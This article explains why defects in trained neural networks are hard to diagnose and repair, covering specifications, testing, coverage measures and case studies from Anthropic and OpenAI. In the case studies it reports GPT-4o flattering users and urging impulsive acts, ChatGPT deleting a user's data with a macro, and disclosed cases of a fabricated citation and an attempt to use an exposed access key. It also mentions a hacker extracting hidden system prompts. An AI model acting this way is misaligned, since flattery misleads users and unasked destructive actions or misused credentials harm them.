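# How limited understanding of deep neural networks hinders the repair of their defects

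## What is a defect in a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by doing arithmetic with a large set of numbers. People choose the form of the arithmetic, and an automatic procedure called training sets the numbers. Networks with many successive stages of arithmetic are called "deep". Deep networks now transcribe speech, read medical scans, help drive cars and generate chatbot answers.

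When a deep neural network produces a wrong output, its developers can usually reproduce the error by running the same input again. But they often cannot tell what in the network caused it, which change would correct it, or what else that change would affect. How much this lack of understanding hinders repair depends on what counts as a defect and what counts as understanding one.

### Neurons, weights and training

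A neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. One common function, ReLU, replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. Neurons that take the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, writes a layer as f(Ax + b), where x is the list of inputs, A the table of weights, b the biases and f the fixed function. A network is a chain of such formulas. Training adjusts both the weights and the biases, and the word "weights" commonly covers both.

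Training needs a loss, a formula that gives a high number for bad outputs and a low one for good outputs. For a photograph of a bicycle, the loss is high if the network gives the label "bicycle" a low probability. In gradient descent, the training program computes whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The program starts from random weights and repeats this over many examples, and nobody picks the final value of any weight.

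Language models are trained in several rounds. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare the model's answers, a second network learns to predict those ratings, and further training adjusts the model's weights to make answers with high predicted ratings more likely. All rounds adjust the same weights, so a later one can disturb what an earlier one achieved. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, that developers have much less power to design specific behaviours than in traditional software and that "you're sort of growing it" instead.

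### A wrong date and a wrong bicycle

*Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) uses the example of a function, next_date, which takes a year, a month and a day and must return the following day in the Gregorian calendar. Suppose a programmer's version returns 31 April as the day after 30 April. She runs it in a debugger, a tool that can halt a program at any line and display its current values, and finds that the check for whether the month has days left uses "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". She fixes it by changing one symbol. She can also work out what else the change affects, because the two versions of the line differ only on the last day of a month. She finishes by testing the last day of every month, including in leap years.

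Suppose that an image classifier outputs "motorbike" for a photograph of a bicycle. The developer can rerun and halt it as easily as an ordinary program, but the lines she halts at only multiply and add. They work correctly and are the same for every photograph. Classifiers differ in their weights, and the median network in the debugging benchmark from *Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo and colleagues, 2026) has about 23 million of them. Millions of weights contribute to the motorbike score, and a small change to almost any of these would move it slightly. Countless combinations of changes would therefore change the output to "bicycle", and nothing in the arithmetic shows which one is the correction. The same weights also help to produce the scores of every other photograph, so the error can't be isolated like a bug that occurs only on the last day of a month.

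*Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026), an overview from a software engineering laboratory, draws the same contrast between a conventional program, which fails at a line a developer can point to, and a network, which has no such line. Inspecting the weights one neuron at a time does little to locate a defect. Leland Teschler, an editor in the engineering trade press, notes that the weights would most likely look like random noise, because useful features emerge only from many neurons in combination.

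### Bugs in the training program

The program that trains a neural network can, however, have bugs much like the date bug. It is ordinary code with ordinary settings, and developers can get both wrong. They may choose a bad learning rate (the size of the steps in gradient descent) or forget to rescale the input data. *DeepLocalize* (2021) describes a tool that looks for such faults by recording values during training. When training works properly, the mean and spread of the weights keep changing. If they stay constant, the learning rate may be wrong, and the developer can correct it and train again.

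A bug in the training program affects the weights. *Distortion and Faults in Machine Learning Software* (2019) reports an experiment with a bug planted in a training program for handwritten digits. The program still ran and produced a full set of weights, but the weights were unsuitable. The cause of such a defect, however, is in code that a person wrote and can read.

*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova et al., 2019) points out that a network may still misbehave when the code that builds it has no such bugs, for instance because the training examples were unrepresentative. If nearly all the two-wheelers photographed at dusk in a training set are motorbikes, a correct training program will produce weights that favour "motorbike" at dusk. Defects like this, which lie in the trained weights rather than the code, are the hard ones to repair.

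The vocabulary comes from software engineering. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), following an international standard, distinguishes a failure, in which a system does not perform as required, from the software fault that can produce it. By analogy, a failure in a neural network is a single wrong or unwanted output on a particular input, and a defect is whatever in the trained network makes it produce a class of failures. A classifier that mislabels most bicycles at dusk probably has a defect. A single mislabelled bicycle is a failure but may not be evidence of a defect, since, as *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) notes, no statistical model is right every time.

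### The missing specification

Kästner prefers to avoid the term "model bug". A bug is a departure from a specification, which states the right output for each input. next_date has a specification, but his other example, a classifier that judges whether a scan shows cancer, does not. Its developers have only a description of the task and a collection of scans with known diagnoses. They would not reject the classifier for misjudging one scan, and 90 per cent accuracy might be pretty good. Bollig explains that such tasks lack a specification because it is extremely hard to write down when a picture shows a dog, and anyone who could do so would probably not need a neural network.

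People can write partial specifications for neural networks. They can state some desirable properties exactly, such as that a tiny change to an image should not change its label, or that a loan decision should not depend on a sensitive attribute. Developers can also treat their labelled examples as the specification, but *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) objects that this covers only inputs very close to each example, and that the examples themselves can be faulty. Kästner concedes that ordinary software rarely has a complete formal specification either. Still, some errors in ordinary software are obvious without one, such as a date function returning 31 April.

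With language models, even that agreement can disappear. Developers write long documents on how their models should behave, and Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested such documents in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They gave twelve models more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values, and the answers diverged substantially in over 70,000 cases. They then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published document. Where these models disagreed most, it was far more likely that all five violated the document on the same request, and in some of those cases its principles directly conflicted. The three models used as judges reached only moderate agreement on which answers complied (0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). In cases like these, it is unsettled whether a model has failed,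 let alone whether it has a defect.

### What it means to understand a network

When people say that nobody understands neural networks, they may mean the training process, the mechanism of the trained network, or the cause of a particular output. A developer can understand one of these well and know almost nothing about the others.

Researchers understand training best, at least as a procedure. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that researchers understand those lines well enough to teach them. (Theories of generalisation address the separate question of why the trained network works on new inputs.) Once training ends, the same researchers have every weight and can compute every intermediate value, yet nobody Lillicrap and Kording know feels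 able to say how the network tells a cat from a dog. Developers therefore have plenty of information about the network, but lack an account of those numbers that is short enough to grasp and good enough to predict behaviour.

Bollig has a pair of tiny networks that make the difference visible. Both take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, pass them through three ReLU neurons and combine the results. In one network all the weights are 1, −1 or 0, and a line of algebra shows that it returns the larger of the two inputs. The other has the same structure and less tidy numbers:

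- h₁ = ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂)
- h₃ = ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂)
- output = 0.24h₁ + 0.84h₂ + 0.97h₃ + 0.07

Bollig remarks that it is less clear what this one computes. He lists three results: 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. It seems to approximate the same function, but the inputs 100 and 0 give 107.9, which is a failure if its makers wanted the maximum.

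This network is small enough to work out the reason by hand. The first neuron adds a surplus of about 0.08x₁ to the output, and the second normally subtracts about the same amount. When x₁ exceeds roughly eleven times x₂, the sum in the second neuron turns negative, ReLU replaces it with zero, and the surplus remains. This explains the mechanism for inputs of zero or more, and the cause of one wrong output, but explaining how the weights came to have these values would require knowing about the training.

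It is not known whether anything comparable exists for large networks. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that it does for complicated tasks. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a compact set of rules for Go, and when they wrote, nobody had managed to compress a network for recognising everyday images below about 100,000 numbers. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) argues that some description shorter than the full list of weights should be possible, though it is not guaranteed. Both views may be right, since a description with 50,000 entries would be shorter but still of little use to a person.

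Recent experiments suggest that neural networks are hard to understand more because of how they acquire their weights than because they consist of numbers. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) studied a network for the video game Breakout whose weights the language model GPT-6 Astra had written directly, without training. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were non-zero. Two AI models, which could analyse the weights but not run the network, translated it into ordinary Python code that chose the same move in all 49,189 game states tested. On handwritten digits, where there is no neat program to write down, Astra's networks were right about 50 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for a trained one. When Astra examined the weights of trained networks for unfamiliar games, it recovered where things were on the board but mostly missed how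 the game worked. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports a similar result for small image classifiers. Claude Opus 5.5 was right mainly about the two ends of the network, and its claims about the computation in between were unreliable.

### What a repair requires

A full repair means finding the cause, choosing a change that removes it, and knowing what else the change does. In the date function, one line was enough to establish all three. In the untidy little network the cause is known, but choosing the change and working out its other effects still take care. The obvious remedy is to silence the first neuron by setting 0.24 to zero. This corrects the output for 100 and 0 to 99.98, but it also changes the output for 4 and 9 from 9.03 to 8.28. The second change is a regression, an output that was right before a change and is wrong after it.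 Setting both 0.33 and −0.1 to zero works better, because the failure disappears and 4 and 9 give 9.04. But changing −0.1 alone leaves the failing output unchanged at 107.9, so a developer who tried one edit at a time would probably have discarded that half of the repair.

Faro and colleagues saw this happen in much larger networks. They had an AI agent plant two or three bugs in each of 42 public networks, so that undoing any single bug recovers less than a fifth of the lost performance. They then gave 19 AI models 25 minutes to repair the damage. Thirteen of the models located bugs in at least two thirds of their attempts, but the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, repaired 73 per cent of the networks and the second best repaired 35 per cent. The most common failure was to make a correct edit and then undo it, usually because the score had not changed.

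Planted bugs are also easier to repair because a version of the network without the bug exists, and a repair can aim to match it. The bicycle classifier never had a version without its defect, so its developer has no earlier weights to restore. She would need either an account of the mechanism or the complete specification that nobody could write to be sure of a change's side effects.

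## What do developers do when a model gives a wrong output?

Developers rarely know the mechanism behind a wrong output or have a complete specification of what the model should do, but they still have to respond. They usually add an instruction, filter the output, retrain on new data, change what training rewards, or return to an earlier version. Any of these can stop a failure without anyone learning which weights produced it. These responses differ in what the developer must assume about the cause and in how much of the defect they leave in place.

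### Instructions and filters

The quickest way to respond to a language model's wrong output is to add an instruction against it to the system prompt, a text that developers place before every conversation. Developers can do this without training the model further, but they are assuming that it can already behave properly and only needs a reminder. The instruction doesn't change the weights, so the defect remains, and the failure may return whenever the instruction is missing or the model doesn't follow it.

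Adding a line to a system prompt to fix one problem can also cause another. In spring 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was preparing its programming tool Claude Code for a new model, Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. Its engineers added an instruction to keep the text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal tests showed no regressions, and the instruction went live on 16 April. While investigating complaints about the tool, the engineers then removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. They found that the new line had lowered scores on one test by 3 per cent, and deleted it on 20 April. This procedure identified the line that lowered the scores, but not why a word limit would make a model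 worse at programming. Anthropic says that writing at length makes Opus 4.7 better at hard problems, which may explain the drop, although the older Opus 4.6 lost 3 per cent as well.

Engineers found an ordinary bug in the same investigation. To save costs, the code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. But it also deleted reasoning at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. The bug was hardly easier to find than the harmful instruction. It got past human reviewers, automated reviewers and several kinds of tests, and the engineers took more than a week to find it. Once they found it, though, they could read exactly what the code did wrong and correct it.

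An output filter is a separate program that checks what a model produces and blocks or replaces bad outputs. Developers can build one without knowing the cause of a failure, as long as they have a way to recognise it. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), an interview study of machine learning engineers, lists "manual rules and guardrails" among the ways they keep models working, along with on-call rotations and teams that inspect alerts about data quality. Such a rule is easy to write when an output is obviously wrong, such as a negative price. It helps little when a classifier labels a bicycle "motorbike", because the filter would have to recognise bicycles better than the classifier does to spot the mistake.

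### New data, new rewards and old versions

A developer who retrains on new data assumes that the old data lacked something. In *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (Zohra and Johnson, 2025), one researcher describes a model that was especially bad at identifying names that sounded as if they came from a certain ethnic group. The researcher looked for datasets with many such names, added them and retrained. It is sensible to guess that the original data had too few of these names, and such guesses are probably often right. But the guess is still unproven if the failure disappears, because enough correct examples might also override a defect with a different cause. Retraining can also change every weight in the network, so the model can get worse on inputs unrelated to the names.

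Academic repair methods depend on similar guesses. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) sorts 36 of them by what they change. Methods that retrain the whole model assume a flaw in the data or the training process. A second group assumes a badly trained layer or an unsuitable structure, and a third assumes a few badly trained neurons. A developer whose model has misclassified a bicycle has no obvious way to know which assumption is true before choosing a method.

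Developers can change the reward for models trained by reinforcement learning. Several scoring procedures, called reward signals, may rate each answer on different qualities, such as correctness, safety, or whether users like it. A developer who removes a signal or reduces its influence assumes that it encouraged the failure. The change affects only future training, so a finished model keeps its existing weights. Any answers that model wrote under the old reward may also remain in the next model's training data.

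Rolling back to an earlier version of the model requires only that the earlier version was better. It restores the old weights exactly, so it also undoes any regressions that came with the update. However, the developer loses every improvement in the update and doesn't learn which part of it was at fault. Rolling back also can't fix a defect that was there from the first version.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

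OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the company traced an unwanted behaviour to its source. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of the model's metaphors asked for those words to be included in the check. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the release and that of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but nobody considered this especially alarming.

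The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. This time it found that they were concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT offered. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin", so mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent under Nerdy as elsewhere. The Nerdy system prompt explained some of this, because it included instructions to use playful language and enjoy the strangeness of the world. But it did not explain why goblins had become more common from one model to the next, and the investigators suspected that training was a cause.

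They used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to compare answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning and that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the answers containing either word in 76.2 per cent of the datasets examined.

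The reward had applied only with the Nerdy prompt, so the goblins that appeared without it still needed explaining. The investigators plotted how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates had risen by nearly the same proportion. They concluded that the habit had spread from one setting to the other. They also describe how it could reinforce itself. Training rewards a playful answer that happens to contain a goblin, the model writes more such answers, developers reuse some as fine-tuning examples, and the next round of training starts from a model that mentions goblins more often. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with the two words. Further work identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics of the same kind, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

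OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered training examples with creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before anyone knew the cause. Employees who tried that model in Codex noticed the goblins at once. Although OpenAI knew by then where the habit came from, it still handled it in the finished model by adding an instruction to suppress it. It also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creature references.

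The evidence for the cause seems good, if "cause" means the part of training responsible, but all of it is indirect. The reward favoured the words, and the two rates rose together. Mentions fell after Nerdy's retirement, but that was bound to happen once nobody could choose the style that produced two thirds of them. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the reward and compare how often each version mentions goblins. OpenAI describes no such test, and writes that the evidence "suggests" transfer. It also doesn't say which weights are responsible for the habit. The investigators worked from training records and the model's outputs, and seem not to have needed the weights.

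Several things made this defect easier to trace than most. A word is easy to count across millions of answers and at every stage of training. This word was concentrated in one small part of the product, which pointed to one part of the training. OpenAI also had the rewards, practice answers and fine-tuning examples on file, which a developer who builds on someone else's model does not. Even so, about four months passed between the first count in November and the retirement of Nerdy. A wrong diagnosis or a false statement about tax law has no telltale word to count, and may have nothing in common with the model's other mistakes.

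### The sycophancy rollback

A year earlier, OpenAI had faced a behaviour that was more harmful and harder to count. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had realised this by Sunday 27 April. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

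OpenAI had tested the update on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, programming, personality and other matters, and the results generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who received the update seemed to like it. However, an A/B test that measures approval is poor at detecting flattery. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. The only warning came from expert testers who spent time talking to the model, some of whom said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against the favourable results, released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

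OpenAI's published document on model behaviour already had a whole section against sycophancy, as Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025). But nobody had turned that section into a test that could delay a release.

OpenAI established the cause much less firmly than it later did with the goblins. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer explanation a few days later was more tentative. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each "may have played a part" when combined. One change was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the changes together had weakened its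 main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably added to the problem by favouring agreeable answers. It had seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

If this is right, no single change was the defect. Faro and colleagues' benchmark had the same difficulty, since undoing one of its planted bugs recovered little of a network's performance. To find out how much each change contributed to the GPT-4o update's flattery, OpenAI would have to train versions with different combinations of the changes, and neither post reports such a comparison. Outsiders had even less evidence. Fortune reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator compared what he claimed were ChatGPT's hidden system prompts from before and after the rollback, and found differences in wording that could have produced the flattery. If they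 did, the flattery came at least partly from an instruction rather than entirely from the weights.

The rollback worked regardless of who was right about the cause. It took days, while the goblin investigation took months, and it required only a copy of the old weights and a judgement that they were better. But the cause mattered for the next update. OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behavioural problems, even when the evidence is an expert's impression and the metrics look good.

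In both cases people noticed the problem before any test detected it. OpenAI has since tried to automate some of this detection. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using language models to search past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for those in which the user's mood deteriorates. Such conversations are roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's document on model behaviour. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro in ambiguous terms, and ChatGPT supplied one that deleted entire rows and, with them, all of the user's data. In another, ChatGPT ended almost every message with the same question, eight times in a row. More capable models were better at finding such cases and at judging how serious they were. Sheahan calls this diagnosis, and the model reading the conversation can indeed diagnose what went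 wrong in it, for example that ChatGPT should have asked which cells to delete. Finding out what in ChatGPT's training led it not to ask requires a separate investigation.

That investigation may come long after the report. According to *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026), OpenAI introduced a framework in September 2026 for disclosing misbehaviour sooner, whether or not the company has "fully explained or mitigated" it. The first six disclosures included a fabricated citation and an attempt to use an exposed access key.

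### What developers report about their own practice

Companies choose which cases to publish, and solved cases make better stories than unsolved ones. Studies of ordinary developers are a useful check on these accounts, although most are small and the largest is old.

In *Repairing Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Islam, Pan and colleagues looked for fixes to 415 bugs from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, and 555 from GitHub, where they share code. Each bug involved one of five software libraries for building neural networks. They found fixes for 320 of the Stack Overflow bugs and 347 of the GitHub bugs, and two doctoral students sorted the fixes into 15 types. The most common type on Stack Overflow (18.8 per cent) changed the shape of the input data, for instance by putting the colour channels of an image where the network expected them. On GitHub, the most common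 type (17.6 per cent) adapted code to a new version of a library. Most of these fixes were to the code that builds and trains networks, where a person can find the mistake by reading.

Even there, repair was unreliable. The researchers picked 100 of the Stack Overflow fixes at random, read the replies to them, and found that 29 had introduced at least one new bug. The true figure may be higher, because this method misses bugs that nobody mentioned in the replies. They also examined 50 posts about crashes. Eleven included no error message, and in 20 of the other 39 the fix was unrelated to the message. More than half of the newly introduced bugs caused crashes, which are hard to overlook. A regression in a trained network is usually harder to notice, because the network still produces an output that looks like any other.

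Zohra and Johnson asked more directly about unwanted behaviour in networks. Their recruitment survey drew 228 responses, of which 172 passed an attention check, but after further screening they had completed only four interviews, all with academic researchers. These four mostly worked by hand, printing intermediate values, checking the dimensions of their data and keeping logs of failures. One preferred to have ChatGPT write the code for such checks. They also used commercial tools that record and plot training progress. Zohra and Johnson conclude that the available tools can show that something is wrong but give little help in understanding why. The participants wanted better advice from their tools, but doubted that one tool could test, debug and repair a network automatically. One said that a program could check dimensions but that "deeper issues require human intervention". Interviews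 with four academics can't show how common these practices and views are in industry.

Other interviews suggest that developers have no standard procedure. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn and Yang took 18 practitioners through the same scenario of a failing image model and found that they handled it in many different ways. Some wrong outputs may get little attention. The 15 practitioners who spoke to Damian, Lyu and Lo (2024) had different priorities, and efficiency came before correctness for applications that must respond in real time.

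The most direct evidence on why companies do not adopt academic repair tools comes from interviews with 22 developers in a range of fields, reported in *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Among the main difficulties the developers described were regressions, collecting test data, and differences between a model's performance in testing and in use. In a later study of repair methods, You and colleagues draw two reasons from the interviews. First, developers do not trust the published results, because researchers test their methods on different data and under different conditions, and some have used part of the test set to make the repair, which can make a method look more effective than it is. Second, developers fear that a method will correct the errors it targets but harm something else, such as the model's fairness, its resistance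 to small disturbances in the input, or its accuracy on inputs it previously got right.

The distrust seems justified. You and colleagues collected 36 methods but had to leave out 19 that they could not obtain, reproduce or adapt. The fear of side effects is reasonable too, since accuracy can rise even when a repair introduces many new errors. Suppose that a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly and a repaired version labels 920 correctly. The repair may have corrected 20 errors and introduced none, or corrected 70 and introduced 50. In the second case the model now fails on 5.6 per cent of the photographs it used to get right. You and colleagues give the example of doctors who know from experience where a diagnostic model goes wrong. After an update the model may fail on different cases, and the doctors may go on trusting it there.

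## What can testing tell developers about a failure?

A developer who is worried about regressions can run the old and new versions of a network on the same test inputs and see which outputs differ, but she then has to decide which outputs are right. Software engineers call the source of the right answer an oracle, and the difficulty of finding one is the oracle problem. A calendar is the oracle for next_date. For a network that recognises bicycles, the oracle is usually a person who has written down what each test photograph shows.

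### Who says what the right output is?

Such labels take a lot of work to produce. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a network that detects malicious software. Even a security professional has trouble telling whether a program is malicious without running it, and running large numbers of programs in isolation is slow.

Labels can also be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions for language models. The reference answers to 16 of them were incorrect or made no physical sense, so training a model to give those answers would add defects.

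Test questions can be flawed even when they are easy for people. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wanted to test models on tasks that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They wrote several variants of each question and kept 251 groups of variants in which at least three of four people had answered the original question correctly. After an audit, they discarded 115 of these groups because of ambiguous wording or pictures, inaccurate reference answers and similar problems.

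Two testing methods don't need labels. In differential testing, developers give the same input to several networks built for the same task. If one driving network steers left and the others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong. In metamorphic testing, developers change an input in a way that should not affect the output, and check whether the output stays the same. In an example from Pei and colleagues, a driving network correctly turned left when given a photograph of a road, but turned right, into the guardrail, when given a slightly darker version. This test also gives a first hint about the cause, since only the brightness had changed.

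Both methods detect inconsistent outputs, so they miss consistent errors. A classifier that labels a bicycle "motorbike" at every brightness passes the metamorphic test, and three classifiers that all make this mistake pass the differential test. Different networks do fail on the same inputs. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 language models from three companies, and 15 of them failed the same variant of a question about spatial relations, while the other three variants caused few errors.

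### Neuron coverage

Tests can only sample the possible inputs, so developers need a way to choose which inputs to test. For ordinary programs, they often measure code coverage, the share of the code that their tests run. A bug in a line that no test runs will stay hidden. This measure is nearly useless for a neural network, because almost any input runs all of the code. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues examined, one random input ran 100 per cent of the code but activated fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons.

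They therefore proposed neuron coverage. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold, t, on at least one test input:

neuron coverage = number of covered neurons / number of neurons

Bollig's small network uses three ReLU neurons to approximate the larger of two numbers. With the threshold t at zero, the inputs 4 and 9 produce neuron outputs of 3.12, 9.77 and 0, so coverage is 2/3, or 0.67. The inputs 3 and 2 activate the third neuron as well, which raises coverage to 1. The network is nearly right on both tests, and a developer who relied on coverage would stop there. But for 100 and 0 the network returns 107.9 instead of 100, because the second neuron is off while the other two are on. Neuron coverage ignores such combinations. It also depends on the threshold, and with t at 2 the same two tests cover only 0.67 of the neurons.

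Pei and colleagues' program, DeepXplore, used neuron coverage to generate tests. It starts from an input to which several networks give the same label, c, and picks one of the networks at random. It then adjusts the input, much as training adjusts weights, to increase this quantity:

(the other networks' scores for c) − λ₁ × (the chosen network's score for c) + λ₂ × (the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet)

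The first two terms push the networks towards disagreement, the third raises coverage, and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. To keep pictures realistic, the program can be limited to changes such as altering the lighting or adding small dark patches like dirt on a lens. The program found thousands of errors in 15 networks, on average about one a second on a laptop. When Pei and colleagues retrained networks on the new inputs, accuracy improved by up to 3 per cent.

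These results do not show that coverage helped, because the program was also searching directly for disagreements. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) made this objection to the early studies in general, attributing their success to the search for adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the objection. They took two standard methods of making adversarial inputs and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. With different settings, they produced 2,095 sets of tests for eight networks and checked whether the sets with higher coverage caused more errors. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and errors, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also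 tended to go with less natural pictures, which makes any failures less useful to a developer whose users will never submit such pictures. However, the researchers counted only successful adversarial attacks as errors, so the study provides little evidence about ordinary failures, such as an error on a picture of a bicycle at dusk.

A later version of the measure, NLC, drops the threshold and calculates how widely the neurons' outputs vary. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can then lower the score. If two tests make a neuron output 10 and −10, the variance is 100, but two more tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lower it to 62.5. NLC avoids this by ignoring any test that does not raise the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times,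 the lowest score was up to 10.42 per cent below the highest. They also point out that a set of only unusual cases could reveal many failures while covering little of the network.

Coverage has done no better on language models. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied several coverage measures to models such as BERT and GPT-2, which are old by current standards. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32 per cent more coverage than inputs with random noise, so the measures seem to respond to anything new, whether or not the model gets it wrong. The measures were better at judging how varied a set of tests was, ranking the sets as expected in 26 of 33 cases for one kind of variety and 30 of 33 for another. Developers can reasonably use coverage to check that their tests are not all alike, but it is weak evidence that the tests have found the defects, and it does not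 help explain the failures that the tests do find.

### Grouping failures

If testing finds enough failures, a developer can look for what they have in common. HUDD, a method that Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues published in 2021, does part of this automatically. For each image that a network gets wrong, HUDD calculates how much each neuron contributed to the output. It then groups the images with similar patterns of contributions, and an engineer looks through each group. If one group is mostly images of bicycles at dusk, she has a plausible cause and knows which photographs to collect for retraining.

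She may still pick the wrong feature, because those bicycles might also all face away from the camera. She can check by testing the network on bicycles seen from the side at dusk and from behind at noon.

Some researchers try to find the features automatically too. Formica, Zanenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis*, build on a method that extracts rules of the form "if these two neurons are below these values, the image shows the digit 1". On handwritten digits, such rules were right more than 99 per cent of the time, but on average each applied to only about 60 per cent of the images with the feature. On an object detector, they were right 74 per cent of the time and applied to 32 per cent of such images. Formica and colleagues combine several rules, which together apply to more images with little loss of accuracy. But someone must first list the features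 to look for, and the list may omit the one that caused a failure.

Other models can sort a language model's failures by cause. Kelly and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.2 to classify the main cause of one wrong answer for each question that each model failed. It attributed 73 per cent of wrong answers to visual perception, including 31 per cent to misjudged positions, directions or paths and 23 per cent to miscounted objects. A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, chose the same cause 84 per cent of the time. About one failure in six involved an object that was partly hidden or overlapping, such as keys bunched on a ring. A developer could use this to write better tests, for example by gradually spreading the keys apart until the model counts them correctly. But, like OpenAI's searches of ChatGPT conversations, this method doesn't identify the defect that caused the mistake.

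### Tools that look for the fault

Another group of tools looks for known symptoms of mistakes in the training program. DeepLocalize records values during training. DeepDiagnosis extends it by suggesting a remedy, such as a different learning rate or loss function, if the loss does not fall or the weights do not change. Neuralint checks the program against 23 rules, such as whether each layer fits the next, so it does not need to train the network. DeepFD uses a classifier to recognize different kinds of fault. To produce the classifier's training data, faults were planted in working programs and the training of the resulting networks was recorded.

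*DeepFD* (2022) shows that detecting a fault is much easier than diagnosing it. DeepFD and two older tools detected a problem in 69 to 96 per cent of faulty cases, but DeepFD identified the right fault in only 52 per cent, and the best older tool in 27 per cent. One reason is that symptoms can appear far from their source. DeepLocalize reports where a value becomes abnormal, which is rarely where the mistake is.

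In *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024), Humbatova, Kim and colleagues compared four fault localisation tools on faults from public bug reports and faults planted in working programs. They measured recall, the share of the real faults that a tool names, and precision, the share of the faults it names that are real. When they accepted only the known fix for each fault, no tool averaged more than 0.31 for recall or 0.23 for precision. They then searched for other changes that worked at least as well, training each candidate ten times because identical settings can give different results. When they also accepted these alternatives, one of the tools, DeepFD, reached 0.61 for recall and 0.41 for precision.

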